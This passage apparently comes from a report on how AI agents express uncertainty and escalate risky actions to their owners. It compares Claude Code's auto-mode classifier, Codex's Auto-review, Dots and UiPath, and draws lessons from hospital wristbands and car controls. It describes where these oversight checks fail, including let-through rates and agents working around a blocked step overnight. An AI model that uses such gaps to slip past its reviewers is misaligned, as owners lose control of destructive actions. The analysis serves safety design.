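The other 179 people read explanations worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Some explanations were long, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, some were short, and some consisted only of the answer and the statement of confidence. People trusted an answer more when the wording was "sure", but they also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the bare statement. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement.

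If people read agents' requests in the same way, a long explanation will make an owner more willing to approve a deletion, even if the agent has the wrong address. This is a good reason for a common format to keep the statement of doubt short and separate from the explanation.

The researchers also simulated a model whose words match its internal confidence by keeping only the responses where the two matched, for example where a participant had read "not sure" and the internal probability was low. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that much of the problem lies in the wording, although nobody used a working system of this kind.

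But better estimates didn't lead to better decisions. Participants also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and 82% of the time they picked the model's. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful only helps someone who can find a better one. The database owner may be more able to do so, since checking which copy an address belongs to is easier than answering an exam question in an unfamiliar subject.

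### Two official vocabularies

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have tried to make probability words more precise by publishing a range of probabilities for each one. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a scale for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

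| IPCC term | Range | ICD 203 terms | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
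| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |

An 85% chance is "very likely" on the ICD 203 scale for intelligence reports but only "likely" on the IPCC scale for climate reports. A 60% chance is "likely" on the first scale and "about as likely as not" on the second. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", whereas each ICD 203 range stops where the next one starts. The IPCC's usage has also varied. In 2001, two of its working groups used "likely" only for chances between 66% and 90%.

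Other organisations have their own lists. The University of Massachusetts' *FY 26 Likelihood Rating Scale* (2023) defines an event that is "almost certain to occur" as one with a probability of more than 75%. If one agent followed this scale and another followed ICD 203, both could call an address "almost certainly the test copy", but the first could have a nearly one in four chance of being wrong and the second at most one in twenty.

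Both official systems separate the probability of an event from the strength of the evidence. In an IPCC report, "high confidence" describes the evidence and how much experts agree, and readers are not supposed to convert it into a probability. To avoid confusion, ICD 203 forbids analysts from combining a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. An agent has the same two things to report. It might put the chance at 80% after comparing the address with the hosting account, or after a glance at a file name, and the owner would want to know which. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. An agent would make this mistake if it stated 50% because it hadn't looked.

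Even experts have trouble with these distinctions. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of later IPCC reports, notes criticism that the panel's authors used the scales inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the differences between the scales are still unclear.

### How people read the official words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the IPCC's probability words as intended. They showed 223 people from a university community 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, another could click to open the official table of definitions, and two others saw a numerical range beside each word. The IPCC defined "very likely" as more than 90%, but a quarter of the participants took it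 to mean less than 70%.

The table made little difference. For the four main terms, participants' ranges were entirely within the official ones 13.5% of the time with the table and 6.1% without it. Putting numbers beside the words helped more, cutting the share of best guesses outside the official range from 53% to 41%. The median reading of "very unlikely", officially below 10%, fell from 33% to 17%.

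*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later survey that tested the same idea in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. One group had a link to the table, and the other saw the numbers in the sentence. Including the numbers in the sentence raised the share of estimates within the official range from 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely". It also made people's interpretations more similar across languages. This matters for products used around the world because translation can add to the confusion. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations differed from the IPCC's definitions much more than British readers' did.

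In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested ICD 203 in a similar experiment with 924 members of the public. They measured how much each participant's range overlapped with the official one.

| What participants had | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Words only | 32% |
| A link to the full table | 39% |
| The range, shown when they moved the mouse over the word | 40% |
| The range in brackets beside the word | 66% |

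Fewer than half of the people with the link opened the table, and fewer than half of those with the mouse-over feature reported using it, even though the instructions pointed it out. Even among people who used these aids, the overlap was only 44% and 49%. Even fewer people would probably look at a help page explaining an agent's confidence levels, because users want to finish a job rather than complete a survey.

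Another remedy is to define the words as people already use them. Budescu and his colleagues derived probability ranges from American participants' everyday use, then compared them with how British and Australian participants read the IPCC sentences. About 40% of the readings matched the new ranges, and 26% matched the official ones. The official ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were much narrower than people's natural use.

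The IPCC kept its scale. In a news report by Verma, Howgego and Padma, the IPCC author N. H. Ravindranath argued that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and raised no serious objection. But readers who take "very likely" to mean 65% have no reason to object, because they don't know they have misunderstood it.

Publishing a vocabulary is not enough to make people share it. Hospitals had a similar problem with standard alarm sounds that staff could not learn. A standard for agents would therefore have to put the range beside the word every time, as in "likely (55–80%)". That would reduce misreadings but not eliminate them. With ICD 203, 18% of best guesses were outside the official range even when it appeared beside the word.

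### Whether a common scale would mislead

A shared scale could also make agents look comparable when they are not. If the three models in Kaddour's study had reported their confidence in ICD 203 terms, all three would have averaged "likely" after the work, although their actual success rates were in the "unlikely" range. Before the work, Gemini's average of 99% would have been "almost certain", and the other two would have averaged "likely". An owner who chose the agent with the highest confidence before the work would have picked Gemini, which failed most often.

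Giving each product its own scale doesn't solve this. An owner who sees "very confident" from one agent and a green label from another will still be tempted to compare them. Defined terms at least make errors easier to find. If "very likely" means 80% to 95%, anyone with records of an agent's work can count how often its "very likely" statements came true. Wintle and colleagues make the same point about human forecasters, who can get useful feedback only if their words translate into numbers.

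Makers can also correct an agent's stated confidence before displaying it. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve that converts GPT's stated confidence into its observed success rate, which reduced the average gap from 42 points to 1. Each model would need its own curve, and a curve fitted to coding tasks may not work for other tasks.

However, correction can't add information that the original estimates lack. GPT's estimates barely separated good work from bad, so accurate versions would mostly lie close to its overall success rate of 35%. An agent that states 35% for every task may be perfectly calibrated, but that doesn't help its owner decide which tasks to check. A common scale therefore needs a second test. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses a practical one, measuring how often an agent succeeds if it attempts only the half of its tasks with the highest early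 confidence. If that rate is no better than its usual success rate, the signal isn't worth displaying.

Broad ranges are much easier to check than exact percentages. If an agent uses "very likely" for statements that should come true 80% to 95% of the time, its maker needs roughly 75 decisions with known outcomes to confirm that range with 95% confidence. "Almost certain", at 95% to 99%, takes about 280. Both numbers assume that the true rate is near the middle of the range. Confirming a single figure such as 87% to within one percentage point takes more than 4,000 decisions. The maker would have to repeat the test for each model, harness and kind of task, which may be feasible for a few broad levels but hardly for every percentage.

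An agent without such a record would do better to tell the owner what it has and has not checked. It could say, for example, "The settings file calls this the test copy, but I have not compared the address with the live one." The owner can act on that without knowing how well the agent is calibrated.

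## How escalation differs between current agent products

The product an agent runs in partly determines whether the owner reads a statement like "I have not compared the address with the live one." One product might show the owner the wipe command and wait for approval, another might have a second AI model judge it, and a third might run it without either check. The same product can also do any of these, depending on its settings.

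Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents, and either could do the database repair. Dots are OpenAI's personal assistants, which keep working between conversations and can shop, sign in to websites and use connected apps. UiPath sells a platform that companies use to build agents for their own business processes.

### Claude Code's auto mode

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly with a test in which the classifier caught more dangerous commands than people did.

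Suppose the owner has asked Claude Code to repair the website's database, and the agent now tries to run the wipe command. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out what happens in auto mode:

1. Claude Code checks the command against any rules the owner has written. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule brings up a permission prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets it run.
2. If no rule applies, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder without review. Wiping a database is neither, so the command goes to the classifier.
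3. The classifier allows or blocks it.
4. After a block, the owner sees a notification, and the agent looks for another route or asks the owner for the go-ahead.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the owner approves the action in the prompt.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that leans toward blocking. If it flags a command, the second stage reasons about the command before deciding whether to block it. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model, so the current rates may differ.

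The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files it has opened. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, but this also removes any doubts the agent expressed in them. If the agent wrote "this is probably the test copy" before the wipe command, the classifier would receive the command but not that statement.

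Auto mode therefore stops actions because of danger or missing authority, not because the agent is unsure. It would probably block the wipe, since by default it blocks deleting a database that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. If the owner had named the database, the command would be more likely to pass, even if the owner was wrong about which copy the address led to.

The classifier also has to judge separately whether an action is dangerous and whether the user has authorised it. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond an agent's instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had written as permission. The owner can't see which of the two judgements led to a block. In most sessions even the agent receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", so if it then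 asks for approval, it has to work out the reason.

Claude Code has a separate tool that the agent can use to ask the user questions when it lacks information. However, auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. A user who chose auto mode to avoid permission prompts may therefore also get fewer questions about unclear instructions.

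### Codex's Auto-review

Codex decides what needs approval mainly by where an action takes place. It works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and normally blocks network access. It can run commands freely inside the sandbox but has to request approval for anything outside it. By default, these requests go to the user (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*). OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the alternative, in which a second agent answers them.

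If the website's database were a file in the agent's working folder, Codex could delete it without review, because the deletion stays inside the sandbox. In Claude Code's auto mode, the same command would go to the classifier, which by default blocks irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. If the database were on a remote server, Codex would need approval to reach it over the network, and Auto-review would examine the request.

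OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier: the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant commands and their output. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. So it could detect both the agent's "probably" and the line in the settings file that led to it. Anthropic tried giving its classifier the agent's messages and tool output, and found that the classifier became worse at catching agents that went too far.

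When the reviewer denies a request, it sends the agent the reasons. Codex adds an instruction not to use a workaround to get the same result. The agent may continue only if it finds a much safer alternative. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user.

Few requests reach the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and were not reviewed. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven and asked the user about the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

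Claude Code and Codex also both step in after an agent meets three refusals in a row. Claude Code has a second limit of 20 refusals in a session, while Codex's is 10 refusals in the last 50 reviews within one turn (the work the agent does between two user messages).

If an agent repeatedly had two actions refused and then one allowed, Codex would step in at the tenth refusal and Claude Code at the twentieth. If one action in ten were refused, Codex would never reach its limit, because the last 50 reviews would include only five refusals. Claude Code would resume prompting the user at the twentieth refusal, after about 200 reviewed actions.

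Claude Code then shows the user a permission prompt for the action, whereas Codex displays a warning and ends the turn.

In both products, a user who disagrees with a refusal can overrule it, within limits. In Claude Code, the user can pick a blocked action from a list of recent denials and retry it with manual approval. But the classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, and for those the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Codex has a similar list and allows one retry of the exact action. The reviewer receives the user's approval with the retry but can still refuse it.

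The reviewer can also fail to return a decision. If Codex's reviewer times out, Codex tells the agent that this doesn't prove the action is unsafe. If Claude Code's classifier returns no verdict, the action doesn't run, and Claude Code neither notifies the user nor adds the action to the list of denials.

### Shopping, office work and other tasks

Dots AI agents stop for particular kinds of action, such as purchases. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a payment system that requires a security check for every purchase an agent makes. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user sees the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. OpenAI plans to let users delegate more of this process later.

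To let a ChatGPT dot sign in to a website, the user approves the use of a saved password once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). For other work, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that let users decide what a dot may do alone, along with a separate check before it acts.

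UiPath leaves nearly all of these decisions to the developer who builds the agent. UiPath's *Escalations* explains that the developer creates each escalation and writes a prompt specifying when the agent should use it. A developer could write one escalation for missing customer details and another for large refunds, which would separate cases where the agent is uncertain from cases where the action is risky. But the developer could just as easily write a single escalation for "any problem".

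The developer also defines the fields the agent must fill in and who receives the request. The request can go to a named person, the member of a group with the fewest tasks, or someone the agent picks. If the agent can't find a valid recipient, UiPath creates the task without assigning it. For each possible answer, the developer chooses whether the agent continues or ends its work. The guide doesn't include standard severity levels or a deadline that triggers another action.

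Two other products sort actions by what they do to data, regardless of how sure the agent is. GitLab, a platform for storing and building software, labels its agents' tools as Read, Write or Delete. Administrators can set each tool to "Always Allow", "Always Ask" or "Always Deny", according to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*. Mistral AI's Work agent asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system, according to the company's *Safety and approvals*. A GitLab administrator can let an agent create a file without asking but require approval to delete one, while Mistral's general rule is that the agent asks before doing either.

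The table compares the four main products, with Claude Code in auto mode and Codex using Auto-review.

| Layer | Claude Code | Codex | Dots | UiPath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | A command to approve, or a question sent through a separate tool | The exact action, plus the reviewer's reasons after a denial | For a purchase, the items, total and card | Fields chosen by the developer |
| Meaning | Blocks concern danger or authority, while questions can express doubt | Denials concern danger or authority, and timeouts are a separate result | Consent to a purchase or to the use of a saved login | Whatever the developer's prompt describes |
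| Threshold | The classifier blocks an action; prompts return after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | An action would leave the sandbox; the turn ends after 3 denials in a row or 10 in 50 reviews | Every purchase, the first sign-in to a site, and cases set by the user's rules | The developer's description of when to escalate |
| Appearance | The mode's name in the status bar, and a notification after a block | A warning when the turn ends, and a list of recent denials | A purchase summary with a security check | A task in UiPath's Action Center |
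| Response: possible answers | Approve, refuse, or retry a blocked action | Choose a safer course, or allow one retry of a denied action | Approve or decline | Outcomes chosen by the developer, each leading to "Continue" or "End" |
| Response: no answer | In an unattended run, the agent skips the action and keeps working | After the limit, the turn stays ended | The purchase or sign-in doesn't go ahead | No standard fallback |

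### What a lack of prompts means

In Claude Code, whether the owner sees an approval prompt depends on the mode. If the owner has written no rules of their own, the wipe command brings up a prompt in Manual mode and goes to the classifier in auto mode. In "don't ask" mode, Claude Code refuses the command without asking. In "bypass permissions" mode, the command runs immediately. An owner who sees no prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent did nothing that needed approval, when in fact another model approved the command, Claude Code refused it, or it ran unchecked.

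The starting mode varies too. According to Anthropic's documentation, a terminal session normally starts in auto mode on a Pro, Max or Team plan and in Manual on an Enterprise plan. On a Pro plan, the first session after installation may start in Manual and the next in auto. In October Anthropic announced that it would email Enterprise administrators before making auto mode the default on their plan. A company can set the starting mode for all its users or remove auto mode.

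The mode names don't always clear this up. Manual mode appears as "default" in the settings files, even though it is no longer the default on several plans. In a terminal, "accept edits" is a separate mode that also lets the agent move and delete files in its working folder without asking. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the menu labels Manual mode "Accept edits" because those sessions always pre-approve file edits.

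Users can also use a phone to follow a session running on their own computer. If someone switches that session to bypass mode in the terminal, the phone's menu doesn't change, because the session never reports that mode to the app.

Codex has similar settings. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Guardian Approval* (2026) gives three example profiles. The profile for live systems sends approval requests to the user and limits the agent to reading files. The one for everyday development sends requests to the reviewing agent, and the one for automated tests never asks for approval. Administrators can restrict the kinds of reviewer that developers may choose. In GitLab, "Always Allow" and "Always Deny" both remove the approval card, but the first lets the tool run and the second hides it from the agent.

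Earlier answers can prevent later prompts. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users can approve an action once or approve all actions of that type. If a user adds a command to the allow list, Codex saves a rule so future runs can skip the prompt. UiPath can store a person's decision and apply it automatically to a comparable case. A dot that is already signed in doesn't need to ask again. In each case somebody gave approval, but perhaps weeks earlier and for a slightly different situation.

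Some customers change the settings to suit the job. In Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, describes setting up auto mode so that it doesn't approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, turns auto mode off when working on live infrastructure and checks each command by hand. Two colleagues with the same product and plan may therefore get prompts for different actions.

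### Differences with and without a clear reason

Many of these differences make sense because the agents do different jobs. A fingerprint check suits a purchase because it helps confirm that the account's owner is spending the money. A developer already working in a terminal has less need to prove who they are before approving a file edit. UiPath needs rules for choosing whom to ask because the person who can approve a refund may not be the person using the agent.

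Whether an action can be undone explains other differences. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit project files without review partly because developers use version control, which keeps earlier versions and shows what changed. A company can't take back an email that a customer has already read, so it is reasonable for Mistral's agent to ask before sending one.

Claude Code and Codex both write and run code for developers, so differences in their tasks explain little of how their escalation differs. Some of the differences are still deliberate, as the two companies chose different solutions to the same problem, each with drawbacks. Anthropic hides files and explanations from its classifier to protect it from hostile instructions and persuasive excuses, and accepts that the classifier will sometimes lack useful context. OpenAI gives its reviewer more context and has it judge only requests to leave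 the sandbox.

It is harder to see why Claude Code goes back to prompting the user after 20 refusals in a session, while Codex ends the turn after 10 refusals in the last 50 reviews. Neither company's documentation explains its choice of numbers, though both may have tested them. Codex gives a refused agent a full explanation, while Claude Code usually gives only a fixed phrase, and nothing about writing code seems to require this difference.

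Anthropic's descriptions differ on what happens when nobody is there to answer. Its article on building auto mode says that an unattended run ends when it reaches the limit on blocked actions, while the current documentation says that Claude Code skips the action and lets the agent continue. Ending the run prevents the agent from building on an incomplete repair, and continuing lets it finish work that doesn't depend on the blocked step. An owner who starts the database repair in the evening needs to know which to expect, because by morning the agent may have stopped at the wipe or spent the night working around it.

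## What happens when one signal has several meanings

After months of using Claude Code's auto mode, an owner may come to expect an interruption before the agent destroys an existing file. If the owner then switches to Codex, that agent can delete files inside its sandbox without review. Both products mostly run without interruptions, so nothing on the screen shows the owner that a lack of prompts now means something else.

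Psychologists call this kind of mistake negative transfer, in which a habit learned on one system causes an error on another. Bolton, Riabova and colleagues, in *Negative Transfer in Task-based Human Reliability Analysis*, give two conditions for it: the two situations look similar, and the right action differs. They measure similarity as the share of the old situation's features that the new one also has. If an old product's permission prompt had five features, such as a command, a warning colour and an "Approve" button, and the new prompt has four of them, the similarity is 80%.

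Similarity between systems usually helps people, who can drive a rented car because the pedals are where they expect them. *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions* (Pennings, Landman and Groen, 2025) cites research in which most of what people carried over between similar tasks was useful, and harm occurred when the tasks differed in some crucial element. When two systems neither look nor work alike, people are less likely to apply the old habit. The worst case is therefore a close resemblance with one important exception, such as a new aircraft type with a familiar cockpit and slightly different procedures.

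Agent products may be moving toward similar signals with different meanings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the major platforms have independently converged on structured forms of human oversight. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can ask a user to confirm an action or return it for the user to edit. Companies that develop similar prompts separately can still attach different consequences to them, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with repeated refusals.

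Besnard and Cacitti (2005), in *Interface changes causing accidents*, tested negative transfer by recreating the suspected cause of a fatal error at a steelworks. As Bolton and colleagues describe the experiment, ten people sorted fruit on a screen using four keys, which picked a fruit, selected its box, filled the box and emptied it. After participants had learned the task, the researchers swapped the four functions so that every key did something different. Before the swap, participants made 0.7 errors on average and nobody made more than three. Afterward, everybody made at least two and one person made 15. Bolton and colleagues give the new average as 2.3, but those figures imply an average of at least 3.3. Errors rose either way, although part of the rise may come from the effort of learning any new layout.

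Besnard and Cacitti concluded that such errors are more likely when the new interface doesn't block the old way of acting. An agent product could keep users from pressing Enter out of habit by making them type the database's name before a deletion.

Experiments like this are rare. Pennings and colleagues found only about a dozen recent studies of negative transfer, most of them in laboratories, so they interviewed ten training experts from aviation, medicine and shipping. The experts had plenty of examples but agreed that their professions seldom measure the effects of training. Accident histories also provide examples without measurements. Aviation Week's *Negative Habit Transfer, Part 1* attributes the deaths of seven people on a 1999 flight from Athens to Bucharest to a misunderstanding of the autopilot. The captain had flown 2,213 hours in the Boeing 737 and 270 in the Falcon 900 he was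 flying, so a habit from the 737 is a plausible cause, but the hours alone don't establish it.

### The yellow wristband

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Use of Color-Coded Patient Wristbands Creates Unnecessary Risk* (2005) describes the best-known case of one signal with two meanings. Staff at a Pennsylvania hospital nearly failed to rescue a patient in cardiac arrest because the patient was wearing a yellow wristband, which meant "do not resuscitate" in that hospital.

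A nurse had put the band on by mistake. The nurse also worked at a nearby hospital, where yellow meant "restricted extremity", a warning not to draw blood from that arm or put a drip into it. Another clinician noticed the error in time, and the patient was revived.

Either hospital's code would have worked if nobody had moved between the two hospitals. The clinicians who hesitated had read the band correctly by their own hospital's rules, and they could not have known from a plain yellow band that the nurse had a different rule in mind.

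The state's reporting system then surveyed the patient safety officers of every hospital and outpatient surgery centre in Pennsylvania, and a third of the facilities (139) replied. Of these, 78% used wristbands to show clinical information as well as identity, and nearly all of those relied on colour. Some used five colours, not counting the identity band.

Blue was the most common wristband colour for "do not resuscitate", but in other facilities it meant that a patient had diabetes, had a pacemaker, was likely to fall or was an outpatient. One facility used pink to show a patient's blood type, and another used it for patients who should not receive blood products at all. Some patients arrived wearing their own bands, such as Lance Armstrong's yellow "Live Strong" bands, and only a third of the facilities always required patients to remove them.

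Printed words would have exposed many of these conflicts, but only 48% of the 108 facilities with coloured bands put text on all of them. Of the 21 that had a band for "do not resuscitate", four put text or symbols on it.

The survey counted conflicting codes rather than the errors they caused, so it shows that many nurses and doctors could have made the same mistake, but not how many did. Facilities already worried about wristbands may also have been more likely to reply.

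### Agreeing on colours

Hospitals began to agree on common colours soon afterwards, but they did so region by region. A Pennsylvania task force and an alliance of six western states drew up lists that differed only on "do not resuscitate", which was blue in Pennsylvania and purple in the west.

Sacks (2006), in *Letters to the Editor*, pointed out problems with state standards. Many doctors near Philadelphia also worked in New Jersey or Delaware, as little as 15 minutes away. Hospitals that adopted Pennsylvania's colours might have to change again if a different national standard followed.

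In 2008, the American Hospital Association recommended three wristband colours for the whole country. More than 25 state associations had already adopted them, according to *Wristband standardization* (2008). The table compares the three colours with the most common ones in the Pennsylvania survey.

| Message | Most common colour in Pennsylvania, 2005 | Share of facilities with such a band that used it | National recommendation, 2008 |
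|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | Red | 78% | Red |
| Risk of falling | Green | 31% | Yellow |
| Restricted extremity | Purple | 27% | None |
| Do not resuscitate | Blue | 52% | Purple |
| Blood type | Red | 92% | None |

A change of code can cause negative transfer too. In the Pennsylvania survey, the most common colour for "restricted extremity" was purple, which means "do not resuscitate" in the national code. A nurse with the old habit could repeat the 2005 mistake with a purple band. At the hospital where the patient nearly died, adopting the national colours would have changed the meaning of yellow from "do not resuscitate" to "may fall". A common code removes conflicts between hospitals, but until staff have relearned the colours, they may confuse the new meanings with their hospital's old ones. Printing the meaning on the band protects against both problems, and a hospital can do this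 without waiting for others to agree.

Even after many Ohio hospitals had agreed on common wristband colours, they still marked the most dangerous message, "do not resuscitate", in different ways. Spector reports in *Ohio hospitals looking to conform patients' color-coded wristbands* that facilities in the state had used 19 colours with 28 meanings. More than half of the state association's hospitals had since adopted a common scheme, but it left out "do not resuscitate" because Ohio's rules required a clear band with a logo. The Cleveland Clinic chose purple anyway, another hospital system used blue, and a third used no such band except for patients moving to another facility, partly to protect their privacy. Hospitals also differed in where they recorded the instruction. Sehgal and Wachter (2007) surveyed nurse leaders at academic hospitals for *Identification of inpatient DNR status* and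 found that some hospitals recorded it on paper, some electronically, some on a wristband and some in several of these places.

It is unclear whether the common colours prevented any harm. The figures from Ohio and the national campaign count the organisations that adopted the colours but do not compare errors before and after. Such a comparison would be difficult because serious mix-ups are rare and hospitals learn of many near misses only if somebody reports them.

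Standard colours also can't prevent other wristband failures. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a patient whom staff revived against instructions because nobody had put the band on. In another case, a band wrongly marked a patient as ready for surgery, but the surgical team also checked the paperwork and found that the patient had not consented to anaesthesia. The American Hospital Association told hospitals to treat the medical record as authoritative. For agents, the equivalent is to check the address of the database as well as the colour of the prompt.

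### A gear lever that looked familiar

People can have this problem without moving between organisations if a manufacturer changes how a familiar control works. Between 2012 and 2015, Fiat Chrysler sold some Jeep, Dodge and Chrysler models with an electronic gear lever that looked like an ordinary one. An ordinary lever stays in the position the driver chooses, so the driver can see and feel that the car is in Park. The new one sprang back to the centre after every shift, so the driver had to read the gear from a display.

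Some drivers thought the car was in Park and got out with the engine running, and the car rolled away. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, tested the lever and found its operation "not intuitive", with poor feedback to the hand and eye. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), which opened the second stage of the investigation in February, recorded 306 such incidents in the Jeep alone.

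The cars Fiat Chrysler recalled already had several safeguards meant to alert drivers. If the driver opened the door when the car wasn't in Park, a chime sounded and a message appeared. The engine also wouldn't switch off, as a reminder, but it was so quiet that many drivers didn't notice it was still running. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), which closed the case in June, lists 266 crashes and 68 injuries among 811,586 vehicles.

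The manufacturer and the regulator disagreed about the cause. FCA US (2018), the carmaker's American company, attributed the movement to drivers who left the car without confirming that it was in Park or setting the parking brake, and noted that nobody had found a mechanical or electronic defect. NHTSA held that the lever appeared to break several basic design guidelines, including that controls should work the way people expect. Both accounts can be true, since the lever worked as designed but the design gave drivers reason to believe the car was in Park when it wasn't.

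This evidence is somewhat stronger than the wristband case because NHTSA also concluded from field data that drivers made more errors shifting to Park with this lever, and that more of the cars rolled away. But the lever's resemblance to the old one may not explain all of the errors and rollaways. Fortune (2016) reports that NHTSA later investigated rollaways in about a million Ram and Dodge vehicles with a rotary gear control, which doesn't resemble the old lever. A lack of feedback could cause problems in both designs.

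Fiat Chrysler first sent owners letters telling them to look for the "P" on the display and always use the parking brake. It then changed the software so that the car shifts itself into Park when, for example, it is almost stationary and the driver unbuckles the seat belt and opens the door without a foot on the brake. This protects a driver who has misunderstood the signal, which another chime might not have done. Garages had to install the new software, and by mid-2017 they had done so in 552,612 of the recalled vehicles, or 68%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 16V-240* (2017). Later models also had a lever that stays where the driver puts it.

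Agent owners face a similar problem when a product's defaults change, as happened when Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans.

### Many names for one function

Carmakers have also created the opposite problem by giving one function many names. AAA (2019), the American motoring organisation, counted 40 names for automatic emergency braking across 34 brands, so some brands must have used more than one. It found 20 names for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and 19 for lane keeping assistance.

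A driver who changes cars may not recognise a familiar function under a new name. That is inconvenient, but less dangerous than yellow meaning two things, because an unknown name gives the driver a reason to look it up. Drivers may not check a signal they think they already understand.

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, asked 2,005 American drivers about the names of five systems that steer and control speed but need the driver's constant attention. Each person heard two of the names, with no mention of the carmaker. According to *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2019), 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought a nap would be acceptable with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the rest. Because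 the names were assigned at random, they probably caused the difference, but the survey measured opinions, not driving.

Another experiment did measure driving. For the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), researchers trained 90 people to use the same Cadillac with its logos hidden. Half learned about the system as "AutonoDrive", from material that stressed what it could do, and half as "DriveAssist", from material that stressed its limits. Both versions were accurate and included all the important safety information.

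After the training, 42% of the AutonoDrive group believed the car would avoid a crash if a vehicle alongside moved over, compared with 4% of the other group, according to AAA Oregon. Both groups had been told that the system couldn't do this. The AutonoDrive group also spent more of a 31-mile drive with their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, and were more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond when the system unexpectedly switched off. The name and the emphasis changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Still, it suggests that accurate documentation may not correct the impression a product gives, which matters for agents with modes called "auto" or "don't ask".

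AAA and three other organisations later agreed on common names and asked carmakers to use them, as the National Safety Council's *AAA, Consumer Reports, J.D. Power and NSC Adopt Common Naming* announced. Not all carmakers have done so, and the National Academies' *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025) still lists about a dozen names for adaptive cruise control.

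Common names wouldn't help with a confusing display. In a second study reported by IIHS, 80 people watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes. One icon on the dashboard turned grey when the car detected no vehicle ahead, and another turned grey when the car stopped steering. Most people without a short training session struggled to tell when the steering was inactive. Training helped with that, but many still couldn't explain why the steering had stopped, and most people in both groups misunderstood what was happening when a vehicle ahead was out of range. The study didn't test whether the two meanings of grey caused the confusion, but it does show that people can badly misread signals even within a single product.

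### People who oversee several agents

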